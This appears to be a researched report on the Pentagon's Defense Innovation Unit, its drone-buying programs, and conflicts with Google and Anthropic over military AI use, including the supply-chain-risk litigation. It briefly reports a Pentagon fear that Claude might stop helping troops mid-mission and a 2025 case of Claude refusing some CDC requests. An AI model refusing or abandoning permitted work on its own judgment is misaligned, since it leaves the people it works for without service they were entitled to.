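The Replicator promise that the public could check was thousands of drones in two years, and the available reporting suggests that the Pentagon fell far short. It may still have learned from Replicator how to buy drones faster, which Beck considered more important than the first batch. A separate Pentagon body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over what was left of the program.

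### Drone Dominance

The next program, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, concentrates on simpler weapons, mainly small drones that fly into their targets and explode. DIU helps run the program, which aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027 at an average of no more than $5,500 each. The same money would buy 11,000 Switchblades.

The companies compete in four main rounds called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly and judge the drones. The Pentagon places orders after each round and expects performance to rise and prices to fall from one round to the next. Because the money for production was available before the contest began, the program avoids a weakness of ordinary DIU purchases, in which a company can build a successful prototype and then find that nobody has set aside money to produce it.

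The first round led to orders for about 30,000 drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the second, held in Colorado, involved 1,858 flights by 23 models from 19 companies. All 11 models that DIU tested at long range reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent of drones in the first round reached 10. These figures come from DIU and point to improvement, but the 11 models had entered a long-range category, so they may not be comparable with the whole first-round field.

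The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. With earlier orders, that would bring the total to about 90,000, less than half of the goal. Two more main rounds remain, about six months apart, along with an extra one for drones that drop bombs. The fourth main round is therefore likely to fall in the second half of 2027, leaving little time to build and deliver the chosen drones by the end of that year. Orders and plans also don't show how many drones soldiers have received, which was the gap in Replicator's record.

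### Three portfolios and a new drone office

Drones now have a larger place in DIU's own organization as well. Under Beck it had seven technology portfolios: AI, autonomy, cyber, energy, human systems, space and emerging technology. West cut these to three in 2026, as he explained in DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'* (2026). One covers drones and autonomous warfare, including defenses against drones. Another, "kill webs", covers the satellites, sensors and networks that find targets and pass target data to weapons. The third, "10x", covers technology that offers a large improvement in price, speed or capability.

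AI no longer has its own portfolio. West said it would be "infused into all parts of the business", and the Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Warfare* lists computer vision among that portfolio's interests. The change makes sense for drones, since target-recognition software is of little use without the machine that carries it. But it will also make DIU's AI spending harder to track, because much of that spending will now be part of drone and satellite projects. AI tools for planning or office work, which don't fit neatly into any of the three portfolios, could get less attention, although DIU says it will keep running pilot projects with the most advanced commercial AI.

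The summer's other big change was a new office to oversee the Pentagon's autonomous systems, which Defense One reported in July that Hegseth had ordered (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Hegseth's June 29 memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), gives the office its name and puts it in charge of small and medium-sized drones, unmanned boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons and the AI that controls swarms. The largest existing weapons programs and one Navy drone-boat program stay outside its control.

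The office has powers that DIU never had. It can direct changes to the armed services' drone budgets, decide when a system is ready for mass production, and tell the services' contracting offices to use OTs and CSOs. The deputy secretary settles disputes about money. DIU is assigned to be the office's main point of contact with commercial companies.

The new office could help with DIU's oldest difficulty, which is that it could find a good product but could not make the Army or Navy buy it. The office can put much more pressure on them. But DIU becomes one contributor to decisions that someone else makes. For now the two are close, because West left DIU in October to run the office. Under the June memo, the office's director was to report to the deputy secretary, but a source told Vincent that West would report directly to Hegseth.

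Vincent (2026), in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*, quoted a September 30 memo in which Hegseth called for a buying system whose output was "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in combat". The June memo requires the office to list every program under its control, with costs and schedules, within 90 days of its director's appointment. If the 90 days began when Hegseth named West, the list is due at the end of December.

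### Contracts signed and equipment in use

DIU usually describes its results in numbers of awards. Beck testified that it had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 vendors. GAO's 450 awards through fiscal 2023 and the 81 that Beck reported for 2024 add up to 531, so his total runs through September 2024. GAO counted about $1.7 billion in obligations through 2023, and adding Beck's $404 million for 2024 gives $2.1 billion, about $0.3 billion less than his total. The difference is most likely because Beck counted the full value of the agreements and GAO counted only the funds committed so far.

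An award pays for a trial, so the number of trials that lead to production is a more useful measure than the number of awards. DIU told GAO that 62 prototype agreements had moved to production by the end of fiscal 2023. It put its success rate at 51 percent, counting only projects with at least one finished prototype, and Beck later put it at 56 percent. The 62 agreements are 14 percent of all 450 awards, but that share understates DIU's success because many prototypes were unfinished and DIU often pays several companies to try different answers to one problem. DIU officials considered a success rate of about half a reasonable level of risk, which is probably right for experiments with unfamiliar companies.

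Even the production figure is a count of contracts, not equipment. DIU counts a prototype as "transitioned" when it is completed successfully and leads to a production or service contract with a government customer. Two prototypes of a small underwater drone were ready in 2019, but the Navy did not sign a production contract for one of them until 2023. That project counts as a success, although a startup might not survive a four-year wait.

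Some products have reached their users. Beck said the Army went from an idea to the first small drones for its infantry companies in six months, with $15 million from DIU. Beck also said the Air Force was installing a flight simulator based on commercial gaming software at all its pilot training bases. These examples are more informative than the totals, but DIU chose which ones to cite.

GAO mainly criticized DIU for being unable to tell how well it was doing. Three of DIU's five earlier performance goals had no measurable target. For instance, DIU counted the products that moved to production but did not consistently set a target number. In August 2023 it took on the larger goal of filling the military's most critical gaps at scale. It planned to have measures for this by February 2024 but still had none in September 2024. William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told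 DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly, but needed goals to judge whether it was now delivering at scale.

DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that a working group would set targets for its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO's status page lists all six as open, but its latest dated entries are from May 2025.

West has taken a stricter view of success than his predecessors. He told Congress that getting technology into the hands of troops was "the only measure of transition that matters", but his testimony did not say how much had reached them. In July he promised DefenseScoop that DIU would publish scorecards covering the speed of contracting, equipment fielded and costs saved. To satisfy GAO, the scorecards would also have to include targets, set in advance, for how much DIU meant to deliver and by when.

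## What has Defense One reported about conflicts between the Pentagon and technology firms?

In the best-known disputes Defense One has covered, employees or leaders of technology firms objected to particular military uses of their technology. These firms were much larger than the companies that answer DIU's notices, which have already decided that they want military customers. The disputes usually involved other Pentagon offices. DIU was clearly the buyer in only one of the deals below, a small Google contract in 2020.

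### Google's quiet pursuit of JEDI

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was a plan to move much of the military's data and software to one company's cloud, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Deputy Secretary Shanahan, not DIUx, managed the competition. In April 2018, Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* reported that Google wanted the contract and feared how its staff would react.

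Two unnamed senior defense officials, one current and one former, described Mattis's trip to the West Coast in August 2017, when he spent half a day with Google's Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai and also met people from Amazon. The officials said Mattis left with deep reservations about moving the whole department to the cloud and returned convinced. The current official expected a race between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and considered AI research Google's "key differentiator". Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google had not shown its interest publicly, and employees told Defense One that its leaders had hidden the effort from their own workers too.

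Google did not answer Defense One's questions about JEDI. In June, *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (Bergen, 2018) described Google's cloud division as in the running, but a spokeswoman still would not confirm a bid. In October 2018, Google announced that it would not compete, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. It added that it would have offered to do part of the work if the Pentagon had divided the contract.

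That statement supports Defense One's main finding that Google had seriously considered JEDI, but it does not settle whether Google's leaders deliberately kept the effort from staff. Some secrecy was normal because Pentagon officials expected the losers to protest and were limiting what they said publicly about the competition. Amazon and Microsoft had still appeared at public events, however.

### The protest against Project Maven

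About 3,100 Google employees signed a letter urging the company to stop work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in surveillance footage. Maven belonged to the Pentagon's intelligence office and served the whole Defense Department, though Defense One called it an Air Force program.

Google said it had supplied only open-source software that flagged images for a person to review, sparing analysts tedious work. General Steve Wilson, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, similarly defended Maven, saying it automated repetitive tasks and was "not using machines in a targeting function".

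Employees who spoke to Defense One thought many colleagues would object to providing cloud services for combat, even indirectly, especially if the work drew on Google's AI research. Such objections had some basis in Defense One's own reporting that the company that won JEDI would help the military hit targets much faster, even if troops still chose them. General David Goldfein, the Air Force's chief of staff, wanted to connect computers across the force so that he could make decisions faster than an enemy could respond.

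Wilson's answer did not really address this objection. Software that labels vehicles in a video can shorten the time before someone chooses which one to strike, even though it does not make that choice itself. The employees were asking how much responsibility a supplier has for that result, and an accurate description of the software cannot answer that question.

They also had reason to doubt that Maven would stay small. The senior defense official told Defense One that it was a "pathfinder" for further work between the Pentagon and Google. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, called it a "proof of concept" at a staff meeting but did not say what concept. She promised that Google would not build weapons, but did not define "weapons", and said it would take on no more such work until it had ethical principles. Bergen's later reporting fits the official's account. Gizmodo had put the value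 of Google's contract at $9 million, but The New York Times described company emails in which cloud executives expected it to grow beyond $250 million.

Greene announced on June 1, 2018, that Google would not renew the contract, which was due to end in March 2019. More than 4,000 employees had signed the petition by the time of the announcement. The AI principles that followed ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms, but left Google free to do other military work.

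The defense official also told Defense One that Google's internal dispute was "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner. This was one person's opinion, though Bloomberg repeated it in June. Bergen reported that Google was already unlikely to win before the protests because it had less experience than its rivals with the older systems that large agencies use. The protests probably hurt Google's chances, but it is hard to argue that Google would have won JEDI without them.

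### Google returns to military work

Google's next notable Pentagon deal was with DIU, as Patrick Tucker reported for Defense One in May 2020 in an article that SatNews reprinted in full. DIU ran software on both Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and Google would let it manage and protect the software on both from one console. Google's system checked the user and the device before granting access, whatever network they were on, whereas the usual approach puts a barrier around a network and trusts whoever gets inside.

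Tucker thought the deal showed that Google was overcoming its employees' resistance to defense work. He wrote that it also disproved fears that JEDI, which Microsoft had won by then, would give one company all the Pentagon's cloud business. A contract worth only a few million dollars is weak evidence for either conclusion, and tools to secure an office's software were unlikely to provoke the people who had protested against Maven. The article quoted no current employees, though their views had been central in 2018. Its main source was Mike Daniels, a Google sales executive, who saw the DIU deal as a possible "pathfinder" for more Pentagon work, much as the defense official had seen Maven.

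The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and in 2022 divided its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Defense One's *What Google’s return to defense AI means* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the decision, who called it a long-overdue correction, and two outside experts, who broadly approved. It mentioned that some employees and human-rights groups were unhappy but quoted none of them.

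The article argued that the Pentagon, not any single company, had to be the main regulator of military AI. It credited the Maven dispute with prompting the Pentagon to draft its own AI ethics principles in 2019, which DIU later turned into guidelines for its projects. However, the Pentagon can change principles it writes for itself, and the article left open whether the new administration would do so.

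In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The Information broke the story, and Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account in Fortune's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Nolan describes no role for DIU. The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a lawful use, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

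Nearly 600 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against the deal. Google went ahead and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists that workers had used to organize. Google's competitors OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, while Anthropic, the one AI company that refused, was in court with the Pentagon.

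### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is separate from DIU. Emil Michael led the later talks for the Pentagon as undersecretary, not as DIU's acting director.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest account of what happened in its statement of undisputed facts. Anthropic was already letting the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations when, in fall 2025, the Pentagon asked it to remove all remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough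 to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A senior administration official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the Pentagon objected to putting these limits in a contract because much military work would fall in a gray area and it could not negotiate each use with a supplier. Michael's main worry was that Claude might work out what troops were doing mid-mission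 and stop helping.

Such a refusal was plausible. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version. The court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. This makes deliberate interference by the company less likely, but it also means the two limits would have protected people only as far as the Pentagon chose to respect them.

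On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, restricting the use of its products on security grounds, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei refused and called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

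### Defense One's coverage in 2018 and 2026

Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) appeared just before the deadline. As in 2018, the main findings came from unnamed sources, here people "familiar with the fight" and defense officials. But Defense One could also quote Parnell, Michael and Amodei by name, because both sides were arguing in public. Its focus shifted from whether Google's workers would accept military contracts, the question in 2018, to what the military would lose, partly because Anthropic's objection came from its leaders.

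The article also explained how the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude, the only leading model on its classified networks. A defense official said Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's cloud program. The contest that Defense One covered in 2018 therefore affected which AI the military could use eight years later.

The military used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that US forces relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Iran. General Wilson's assurance about Maven may have been accurate in 2018, but Google's employees were right to worry about where the work could lead.

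Defense One's sources thought the military would need at least three months to regain a comparable tool on its classified networks, and perhaps a year or more to replace everything Claude did. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Seven months is well within the range Defense One gave, but the share of work moved does not show whether the new models do it as well.

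Washington Technology lists other articles by Tucker, including one on startups building AI specifically for troops and another on research suggesting that AI tools can weaken military judgment. The second shows that Defense One also looked beyond the buyer's side of the subject.

### Two courts, two answers

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation the same day. Formal notices followed in early March. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had never used this designation against an American company. The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

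On August 27, the federal court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the first of the two laws. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude and conceded that the model was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings are hidden. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, telling the company "we are very close here". She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

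The government argued that trust matters more with AI than with ordinary software. Its lawyers told Lin that the models were so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them properly, Fortune (2026) reported. If the Pentagon cannot inspect the product, it has to rely on the company. Government lawyer Sharon Swingle warned the appeals court in Washington of new "red lines" and said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a customer who does not trust a supplier can stop buying, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

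Dunbar's answer works for the Pentagon's own contracts, but not for products containing Claude that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. The government can reasonably want to control those as well. It was up to the courts to decide whether the government needed a security designation to do so, and whether it had followed the law in making one.

The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Defense One's same-day report,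 *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), stressed that the label more often goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments.

The rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic's win in California did not remove the designation upheld in Washington. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatened every defense contractor, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

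The court had not decided whether to grant a rehearing by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.
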